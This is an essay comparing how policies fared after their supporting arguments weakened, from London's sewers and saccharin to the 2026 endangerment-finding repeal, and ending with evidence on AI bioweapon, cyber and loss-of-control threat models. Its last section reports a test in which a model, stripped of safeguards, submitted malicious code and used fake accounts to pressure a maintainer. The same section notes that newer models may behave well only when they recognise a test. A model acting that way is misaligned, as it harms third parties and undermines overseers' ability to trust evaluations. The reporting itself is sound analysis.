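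The Harvard programme thinks EPA dropped the science because it would have been vulnerable in court. The legal argument could also make the repeal last longer. A later administration could answer a scientific objection with new evidence and restore the finding, but if the Supreme Court agrees that the act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, only Congress can grant that authority. However, under the *Chenery* rule a court judges an agency by the reasons it gave, so EPA cannot now defend the repeal by arguing that climate scientists exaggerated.

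Trump gave the public a different reason when he announced the repeal, calling climate change "a giant scam" and saying that the finding "had no basis in fact" (Chemnick 2026, *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*). He also promised savings of more than $1.3 trillion. Guillén and Chemnick found that EPA's main analysis estimated costs of almost $1.5 trillion through 2055, mostly because drivers would spend more on fuel and repairs. Those costs leave out damage to the climate and to health, some of which EPA had stopped valuing in dollars a month earlier. When EPA assumed lower fuel prices, it estimated a net saving of $250 billion.

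### The lawsuits

Health and environmental groups sued on 18 February, the day EPA published the rule. Massachusetts followed in March with 24 other states and territories, the District of Columbia and 12 local governments. Makers of electric vehicles, a labour union and several Native American tribes are also challenging the repeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's docket for *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026).

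The D.C. Circuit has not yet ruled on whether the repeal is lawful. On 5 October 2026 it refused to suspend the rule while the case continues. Only a group of young people had requested the suspension, mainly on grounds of religious freedom and due process, so the refusal is weak evidence of how the judges view EPA's reading of the act. The court also declined to pause the case so that EPA could review requests to reconsider the repeal, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a schedule for their written arguments. The docket listed no later ruling as of 25 November. The repeal remains in force, and the case may well reach the Supreme Court.

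The administration's legal theory has already complicated its position in another case. The city of Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for damage from climate change, and the companies have asked the Supreme Court to stop the suit. The Justice Department supports them, arguing that the Clean Air Act makes EPA, not the states, the main regulator of greenhouse gases. That argument is hard to reconcile with EPA's view that the act gives it no such role.

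The department noted in a footnote that EPA had repealed the finding only for vehicles, not for power plants. EPA also planned to repeal its power plant limits, but the White House had held the plan since May. In August, Chemnick (2026) suggested in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* that officials might be waiting until after the Boulder argument, scheduled for 5 October. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told her that the vehicle repeal had already weakened the department's position.

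### What opponents did with RCP8.5

On 16 May 2026 Trump celebrated the end of RCP8.5 on social media. He wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" and accused Democrats of using them to scare Americans and fund bogus research. The IPCC had made no such admission. It does not write scenarios, and the new ones came from a separate group of modellers, who said that emissions would not rise as high as RCP8.5 assumed. They did not say that the old projections of how the climate responds to emissions were wrong.

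McSweeney and colleagues found the false version in the *New York Post* and the *Daily Caller*. *The Australian* reported that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts", although the scientists had published drafts and invited public comments for more than two years. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes most climate regulation, argued in *RCP8.5* (2026) that the scenario had "misinformed" numerous costly rules. That complaint is fair where an agency calculated a rule's benefits from RCP8.5 alone, but it does not apply to the endangerment finding, which predates the scenario.

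The legal record does not show that the exaggeration caused the repeal. EPA finished the rule two months before the scenario paper appeared and three months before Trump's post, and it defended the rule without questioning climate projections. Criticism of RCP8.5 began long before the repeal, so it may have encouraged some of the repeal's supporters. But Trump had been calling climate change a hoax for years, and he would probably have tried to repeal the finding even without the scenario.

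The exaggeration gave opponents a largely true criticism, which they used to discredit research that did not depend on RCP8.5. Climate scientists had published the correction themselves by 2020, but Trump still presented the scenario's retirement as a confession. Hausfather and colleagues observe that the new High scenario describes roughly what would happen if other governments followed his example and abandoned their climate policies.

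It is unknown whether any of this changed public trust. In his order on gold standard science, Trump asserted that confidence in scientists had fallen significantly over the previous five years, but he offered no evidence that RCP8.5 contributed to the decline. Those years began with the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave people many other reasons to argue about scientists.

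## What decided whether the policies survived

EPA repealed the endangerment finding in 2026 without refuting the science behind it, while London kept its sewers after doctors had abandoned the theory behind them. The soundness of an argument is evidently a poor guide to how long the resulting policy will last. The table below compares the seven cases, with saccharin and Alar in separate rows because they ended differently.

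| Policy | Flaw in the argument | When known | Good policy? | What happened | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London's sewers, 1859–74 | Smells do not cause cholera | 1880s | Yes | Still in use | None |
| US acid rain law, 1990 | Some damage exaggerated; main benefit lay elsewhere | 1990s | Yes | Cap stands; allowance market collapsed | Court, over trading rules |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Forecasts unstable and finally too low | From 1985 | Yes | Tightened repeatedly | Agreement among members |
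| Saccharin ban and label, 1977 | Rat tumours irrelevant to people | 1990s | No | Ban blocked in 1977; label repealed in 2000 | Legislature |
| Withdrawal of Alar, 1989 | Risk exaggerated | 1989 | Disputed | Still off food | None |
| Gene-splicing rules, 1976 | Feared epidemic very unlikely | 1977–79 | Disputed | Relaxed from 1978 | Executive |
| ALARA for radiation, 1971 | Harm from tiny doses unproven | Disputed since the 1950s | Disputed | NRC proposed deletion in 2026 | Executive |
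| Endangerment finding, 2009 | Critics attacked a scenario it did not use | 2017–20 | Probably | Repealed in 2026; lawsuits pending | Executive |

Exposing the flaw weakened or ended a policy in only two cases, the gene-splicing rules and the saccharin label. Congress had blocked the saccharin ban itself long before anyone found the flaw.

### Five explanations

A good argument helps officials who want to keep a policy, but it is much less use against officials who want to get rid of it. London's sewers and the acid rain law may have survived because better arguments were ready when the first ones failed. The sewers gained one from germ theory, and the law gained one from research on PM2.5. Nobody had a second reason for the saccharin label, and Congress dropped it. But the NRC proposed to delete ALARA even though radiation limits had gained a new argument when cancer replaced inherited damage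 as the main worry. The endangerment finding did not need a new argument, because the evidence of harm had grown stronger.

Being easy to revise helped policies stay in line with the evidence more than it helped them last. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol on ozone and NIH relaxed the gene-splicing rules, both in response to evidence. But ALARA and the endangerment finding were also open to revision, and the pressure to revise them came from a president. Members of the Montreal Protocol normally need a consensus to change its limits, so no single government can loosen them. An American president can order an agency to reconsider a rule and can appoint the people who will reconsider it. The acid rain cap was too hard to revise, and EPA could not tighten it even when the evidence favoured doing so.

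Visible benefits only partly explain which policies survived. Londoners could smell the difference the sewers made, but the acid rain law's cap has lasted 36 years even though nobody can point to a particular person it saved. It mattered more whether people noticed what a rule took away, as they did with saccharin but hardly did with Alar.

Legal form is a better predictor of which policies survived. The sulphur dioxide cap is in a statute and the CFC limits are in a treaty, and both have survived. The saccharin ban, the gene-splicing rules, ALARA and the endangerment finding all came from agencies, and officials or legislators have blocked, relaxed or repealed each of them, or proposed to. The exception among agency actions is the cancellation of Alar's food uses, which EPA made at the manufacturer's own request. But a statute can also keep a policy in place too long. Congress put the saccharin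 label in a statute, and the label remained for nine years after the FDA withdrew its proposed ban.

Part of this pattern may come from the support a policy had at the start. Legislators pass statutes and governments ratify treaties when many people already agree. A policy with that much support might have lasted as an agency rule too.

The acid rain law and the ozone treaty both survived, although they imposed large costs on electric utilities and chemical companies, which were as well organised as anyone. The last explanation, that policies fail when their costs fall on organised groups, is therefore wrong as it stands. But both policies also benefited these companies. The treaty created a market for substitutes that cost more than CFCs. The acid rain law gave utilities valuable allowances, as Joskow and Schmalensee emphasise in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*.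 At the July 2008 price of $315, a year's supply of 8.95 million was worth about $2.8 billion. Joskow and Schmalensee found clear signs of lobbying for larger shares, though simple models of self-interest did not fully explain how the allowances were divided.

The size of the cost doesn't predict much either, since the NRC proposed to delete ALARA although it expected the industry to save little.

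### Patashnik on lasting reforms and backlash

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik uses six case studies to examine what happens to reforms after they pass. The reforms served the general public and had no powerful interest group behind them. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, concludes from the book that such reforms last best if they change institutions or the way policy is made. The ozone treaty did this by setting up permanent expert panels and a fund for poorer countries.

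In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, Patashnik said that durable policies build coalitions with a stake in them, weaken or divide their opponents, and encourage companies and consumers to make investments that would be hard to reverse. DuPont's change of sides on CFCs fits this description well, but the allowance market fits it less well because several utilities that held allowances joined the lawsuit that led to the market's collapse.

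He also cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell on how long federal programmes last. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4–5% chance of being altered or ended, including a 1% chance of being ended. Over the whole decade, the chance of either is roughly 34–40%. About 15% of programmes end within 20 years, but those that survive the first decade are much safer.

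The endangerment finding was 16 years old when EPA repealed it, and ALARA had been in American rules for 55 years when the NRC proposed to delete it. Age may protect an agency's rule less than it protects a spending programme, since pensioners notice when a cheque stops coming, but few people know a radiation rule exists. Patashnik similarly thinks it is hard to build a broad coalition for public health regulations, even when they do a great deal of good.

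Bipartisan support also matters. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that one party passed alone than a law that half of each party supported, even if both got the same number of votes. The acid rain law passed both chambers by large majorities. EPA made the endangerment finding under a Democratic president, without a vote in Congress, and a Republican administration repealed it.

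Patashnik's more recent work is about backlash. In Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), he argues that a strong backlash needs a motive, the means to organise and a political opportunity. People have a motive if a policy imposes losses on them, threatens something they are attached to or seems to reward the undeserving. The means are money and political knowledge. The opportunity comes when politicians or other groups see an advantage in taking up the grievance. All three were present in the revolt against the saccharin ban. Opponents of ALARA had had a motive for decades, and opponents of the endangerment finding for years, but their opportunity came when a sympathetic president took office.

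None of these conditions requires anyone to refute the argument for the policy. One of Patashnik's examples in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022) is the seat-belt interlock, which had a sound argument behind it.

Patashnik also coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy that used the word "backlash" between 1960 and 2019. The counts were highest in 1964 (171) and 1966 (131), when most of the articles were about civil rights. The next three highest were all in the 2010s, when backlash had spread to health care, trade, immigration and other areas. He calls the count a rough indicator, and it may partly reflect journalists using the word more readily. He attributes the spread of backlash to partisan polarisation, cultural change and the growth of government, which gives more people something to object to.

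Backlash often fails to reverse a policy. Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, suggests eight ways to reduce backlash, including dividing opponents, winning over some of the other party and recognising when a policy threatens people's status. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, want analysts to use a list of warning signs to check a proposal for such risks before it passes. Predicting backlash this way would also test the theory much better than explaining past cases does, because it is easy to find a motive and an opportunity after a repeal has succeeded.

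Eight policies are too few to decide between these explanations, several of which often predict the same outcome. The cases are also not fully independent, because the same president set in motion the repeal of the endangerment finding and the proposal to delete ALARA, which may amount to a single political event. Six of the eight policies are American, and people remember all eight because something notable happened. A rule that rested on a bad argument and expired quietly would probably not be in the table.

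### How often regulators act on a false alarm

A larger study avoids some of these problems. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation, and agreed with the critics on only four.

Hansen and Tickner explain the method in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency. A case counted as a regulatory false positive if regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The phrase comes from a scale used by the UN's climate panel, on which high confidence begins at 67%.

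They found the cases through interviews and a literature search, and most came from just four authors or pairs of authors. For each case they consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then by national agencies, and turned to individual journal articles if no official review existed. They usually refused to call a risk a false positive if expert panels disagreed about it.

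| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss, global warming |
| Alarm that regulators never acted on | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 | Alar |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

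Critics of nuclear regulation considered the danger to a plant's neighbours but not radioactive waste. Nitrites in bacon can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, so American officials reduced the amount instead of banning them.

Hansen and Tickner accepted three cases besides saccharin as false alarms: the FDA's reluctance to approve irradiated food, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a blight that turned out to be mild, and the swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country after a new strain of flu infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu spread, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the campaign after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because of a rare nerve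 disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. They had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution, but their figures support this less strongly than they appear to. Four false alarms in 88 cases is less than 5%, but the share would be 41% if all 32 undecided cases also turned out to be false alarms. Requiring strong evidence of safety is reasonable, since a lack of evidence of harm may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough, but that standard is very difficult to meet. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

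Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, makes the more serious objection that the study counted some risks as "real" without evidence that they had harmed or could harm anyone. It sometimes treated the lack of a known safe dose as evidence of danger, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as fact. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list for others to check. At least one entry is questionable. They list tris, the flame retardant, as an alarm that regulators never acted on, although the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned it from children's clothing in 1977.

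A study of regulators can reasonably leave out alarms that never led to regulation, but those alarms can still do damage. After a small 1998 paper suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, British vaccination rates fell, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The study's definition of a false positive also leaves out overreactions to real risks, such as regulating a chemical that causes a few cancers as if it caused thousands.

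The 88 cases are also a sample of accusations, so they can show how often the critics were right but not how often regulators are wrong. Measuring that would require a random sample of precautionary rules, including ones nobody complained about. For the same reason, the study cannot establish that false positives are rarer than cases in which governments ignored a real danger.

Hansen and Tickner suggest that officials can catch overregulation quickly, but only some of their cases support this. The swine flu and maize decisions ended within about a year because events soon tested them. The saccharin label lasted 23 years, and the FDA approved irradiated spices 15 years after it withdrew approval for irradiated bacon. They describe the damage as mainly economic, apart from the harm the flu vaccine did. Shamoun, Calabrese and colleagues argue that economic costs can also harm health, because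 people who pay for needless rules have less to spend on their own safety.

### Wildavsky, Oreskes and Conway

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. In *But Is It True?* (1995), he examined well-known environmental and health scares and concluded that the evidence for most of them was weak. He is listed as a source for seven of the 88 cases. Hansen and Tickner class five of those as real risks and none as a false positive.

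The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway explain such scepticism differently. Their *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) describes how a small group of politically connected scientists disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Oreskes and Conway argue that these scientists aimed to delay regulation by making settled questions look open, a strategy the tobacco industry had developed. Hansen and Tickner suspect that something similar explains why so many risks called false alarms turn out to be real. They cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists to dispute any risk linked to their products, real or not.

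The evidence on acid rain favours Oreskes and Conway. Wildavsky saw little or no threat to American lakes, forests or crops, and he was right only about the crops. But manufactured doubt cannot explain every case. Scientists who wanted more climate action were among the first to criticise the use of RCP8.5, and some of the biologists who had warned about gene splicing later argued that the danger was small. Saccharin's manufacturers had an obvious interest in arguing that it was safe, and they turned out to be right. Knowing who paid for an argument is a good reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right.

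### What false alarms do to trust

Most measurements of how false alarms affect trust come from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and people soon learn whether each one was right. A cancer warning may take decades to check, so these results apply only loosely to regulation.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings in the years before 2015 were false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different shares of false alarms between 1986 and 2004. After they allowed for other differences, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the share was one standard deviation higher. They also found that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, because the extra casualties from false alarms would roughly cancel out those prevented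 by the additional warnings.

Their data did not show what people did when they heard a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people shortly after 17 tornadoes or warnings. People were less likely to protect themselves in counties with higher false alarm rates. The researchers estimated that a rate ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%.

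However, the number of false alarms people thought they had experienced did not predict what they did. Nearly two-thirds believed that false alarms were rare or unknown in their area, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Both findings are odd if people ignore warnings because they remember being misled. People may react to experiences they can't quantify, or the counties may have differed in some other way. The study covered few counties, and only 11% of the people sampled responded.

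Other results on false alarms conflict. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning. But several earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no effect of false alarms. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a survey of 419 people in Japan after a tropical storm in 2023, found no significant effect on any kind of protective action.

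Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, gave British participants 500 points in each of ten imaginary seasons and asked how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. One group had a 47% chance of a false alarm in each of the first nine seasons, compared with 14% for a group with accurate forecasts. The first group then paid less for protection when a warning came. But this effect was small compared with the effect of the forecast probability, and people still paid more when the stated risk was higher. People who had experienced missed alarms paid more for protection whether or not they received a warning.

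Admitting uncertainty seems to limit the damage that errors do to trust. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, found that false alarms made people less willing to follow advice. According to Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, this experiment and an earlier one by LeClerc and Joslyn showed that errors harmed trust less when a forecast gave a probability instead of a flat prediction. The earlier experiment also found that large errors at the start caused a lasting loss of trust, even when the forecasts later improved. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism.

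## The threat models behind AI safety rules and the evidence for them

The warnings behind AI safety rules are mostly about models that did not exist when experts gave the warnings, so no one could check them right away. The three most common warnings are that AI could help people make biological weapons, that it could help them carry out cyberattacks, and that people could lose control of it. Each depends on a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and how likely and how bad it would be.

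### The steps each threat model assumes

| Threat model | What has to happen | Most disputed step |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Someone who wants to cause mass harm gets past a model's safeguards, learns what they lacked, obtains materials, succeeds in the laboratory and releases the result | Turning advice into success in the laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | An attacker gets past the safeguards, uses the model to exploit flaws before defenders fix them, and does serious damage | Attackers gaining more than defenders |
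| Loss of control | A model pursues something its developers did not intend, has the skill and access to do great harm, and evades the people watching it | Models doing this outside tests, on a catastrophic scale |

In a threat model, harm occurs only if every step happens, so the probability of harm is the product of the steps' probabilities, each given the steps before it. If there are four steps and each has a 50% chance, that probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. A policy with several independent reasons is different because it needs only one of them to be sound.

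Even if the total chance of harm is small, AI could raise it substantially. If AI doubles the chance of success at one step and leaves the others unchanged, it doubles the chance of harm. But the steps may affect each other. Someone who needed a chatbot to write a plan will probably do worse in the laboratory than someone who could have written it unaided.

This is why the biological dispute is mostly about laboratory work. The AI researcher Yann LeCun objected in 2023 that this work was the hard part, according to DailyAI. Researchers have since tried to measure "uplift", which is how much more able a person is to carry out a harmful task with an AI model than without it.

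### The warnings of 2023

In July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a Senate subcommittee a prominent early warning that AI could help people make biological weapons. He reported in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that the models of the time could supply some of the expert knowledge needed, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years they would supply all of it, unless developers added safeguards. Senators from both parties expressed alarm, as Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

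Amodei relied on six months of work that Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts. He described it only in outline and offered senators private briefings on the rest. Secrecy makes sense for this subject, but it meant the public had to trust a company's account of its own research. He made clear that the forecast was an extrapolation from the pace of progress.

Researchers in another early study made a stronger claim, that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic "widely accessible". They based this on an exercise in which three groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, point out that no group used the internet without a chatbot. The study therefore could not show that a chatbot was more useful than a search engine.

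Governments acted before anyone had published that comparison. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to test whether their most advanced models could help with biological or nuclear weapons, and European lawmakers later mentioned biological risks in the EU's AI Act. The US government has since rescinded Biden's order.

### The first comparisons with the internet

Two studies supplied the missing comparison in January 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) conducted one for the research institute RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They had 15 three-person teams play attackers, each in one of four imaginary scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, while the other 11 also had one of two AI models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member. Experts in biology and security then scored the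 plans for feasibility.

The plans written with AI were not significantly better. Mouton and colleagues concluded that helping to plan such an attack was beyond those models' abilities, but they did not measure how far beyond. They also thought differences in skill between the teams had probably affected the scores much more than access to AI had. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

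The press release went further and said that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024) thought this might overstate the results, since the teams had only made plans.

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

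Neither gain was statistically significant, but OpenAI acknowledged that a study of 100 people could have detected only very large effects. It took the result as a sign that the model might help experts find information. The biologists gained more, which does not fit well with the fear that AI mainly helps novices, although the two groups used different versions of GPT-4.

### Was regulation premature?

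The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, responded in April 2024 with *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, which argues that experts had made an "about-face". According to ITIF, alarm about biological weapons had encouraged calls for a new federal regulator and a ban on open-source language models, which anyone can download and modify, but researchers who later studied the question found that chatbots added little to what attackers could already do. ITIF argues that the early proposals would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer from biological attack, and that policymakers should strengthen existing biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

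ITIF was right to dispute the claim that chatbots were already making biological weapons easy to produce. A ban on open-source models in 2023 would have done immediate harm, and nobody had shown that it would prevent anything.

But the new studies could not refute Amodei's warning, which was about models two or three years away. They tested models that already existed when he testified, and he had called those models unreliable. ITIF also treated the failure to find an effect as a finding that there was none. RAND's researchers still took the danger seriously enough to recommend monitoring future models for it.

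Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research in 2025 and made a more careful version of the criticism. They examined two threat models: chatbots helping people gather information and plan, and specialised biological AI helping them design something harmful. They found the available evidence did not support popular fears about either. Most early tests of chatbots had also relied on the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so they were less independent of each other than they seemed.

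Peppin and colleagues complained mainly that researchers had studied information in isolation. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and they cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Specialised biological models also had weaknesses, including scarce data and predictions that often failed outside a computer. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to examine every step from intention to release, and governments to avoid requiring tests that lack a sound threat model.

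They wrote that dismissing the danger "would be irresponsible" and described biological harm from AI as a future risk rather than an immediate one.

Safety assessments often assume that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot easily put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged their guidance on recreating a virus to be accurate. These examples show that words can convey more than sceptics assume. But nobody followed the models' instructions in a laboratory, so the study does not show how often a novice would succeed.

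### The trial of 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that step directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resembled making a virus. The models had no safety filters, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

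The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| What forecasters expected | 12% | 27% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI made no statistically significant difference to the main result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI having cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it from about 7% to about 17%.

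The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these numbers would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The forecasters, who included biologists and people with a strong record of prediction, clearly underestimated how hard the work was. But they had expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial does not rule that out, because the ratio is inside the interval. They had also expected a gain of 15 percentage points, which the trial would very likely have detected.

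Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The pooled estimate makes a fivefold or greater advantage on a typical task unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

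The trial gives some support to both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Participants struggled to get correct answers about molecular cloning from the models, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because watching a procedure teaches things that text does not. But more than half of the internet-only group kept human cells alive and growing, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

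It is also unclear whether the trial understates or overstates the danger. Participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they could work only during the sessions, and a determined attacker might use the tools better than they did, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their experiment for the model to examine.

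One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the current risk. The co-author stresses that the trial addressed only one threat model and that nobody has run a comparable trial with experts, who are harder to recruit. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than any the participants used, so the trial is now a historical baseline.

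Results have been very different for biology tasks done on a computer, without laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes experts. Together the two studies support the premise that AI supplies expert knowledge, but not the premise that novices can use this knowledge to succeed in a laboratory.

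### Safeguards adopted without proof

AI companies strengthened their biological safeguards before the 2026 results appeared. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model required it. The company added filters that check conversations for dangerous requests about weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. It said it might relax the measures if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

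OpenAI made a similar decision that July. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, it placed the product in its "High" category for biological and chemical capability, while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It repeated that admission when it released GPT-5. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejects waiting for an attack before deciding how much protection is enough.

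Scientists at Asilomar in 1975 reasoned similarly when they set strict rules for gene splicing at first and expected to revise them. This reasoning is easier to defend than a claim that the danger is proven, because a later finding of little danger would not contradict it. One drawback, which Anthropic accepts, is that its filters sometimes block legitimate questions. The METR post also gives a practical reason to act early. Good filters probably take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to reveal the danger will not have them ready.

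Most developers had done little to measure the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies, credits only Anthropic with such a trial. In it, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The comparison apparently does not count OpenAI's older study of GPT-4.

By 2026 Anthropic was more confident that its models could help attackers. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it treated the model as capable of helping people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This premise differs from the one Hong and colleagues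 tested, because such groups may already have laboratories and trained staff.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the company's safety report, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic is also judging its own product. A developer may gain from making its models sound powerful or safe enough to sell, so readers cannot tell from its interests whether it is more likely to overstate or understate the risk.

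### Cyberattacks

In 2023 Amodei only suspected that AI might enable large-scale misuse in cybersecurity. Three years later there is strong evidence that models have the skills for it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, but only modestly higher than an earlier preview of Mythos.

Researchers can measure a model's skill at cyberattacks more easily than biological uplift, because a computer can check whether an attack works. Cyberattacks also require no laboratory work, so a model with internet access can carry one out as well as describe it.

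Whether attackers or defenders benefit more remains in dispute. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws first, but many organisations are slow to install repairs. Anthropic's release policy is meant to favour defenders. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. High test scores justify taking the threat seriously, but they do not measure how much damage attackers will do once defenders have the same tools.

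### Loss of control

Loss of control had the least evidence behind it in 2023. Amodei told the senators that such long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" but were "at least potentially real". He thought they were too abstract to address directly and suggested practising on nearer dangers. He and two other witnesses at the hearing, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed a public statement calling on humanity to take these risks seriously. Their case was mainly an argument about what more capable and independent systems might do.

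By 2026 researchers could observe some of the behaviour that the argument predicted. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

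The institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), makes it less likely that the model attacked because of a simple misunderstanding. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. They may therefore behave better in general, or only when they recognise a test.

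The incident supports the premise that a model may do harm that its developers did not want. It gives much weaker support to the rest of the threat model, because the testers had removed safeguards that ordinary users face, and a model that attacks one software project is very different from one that people cannot stop.

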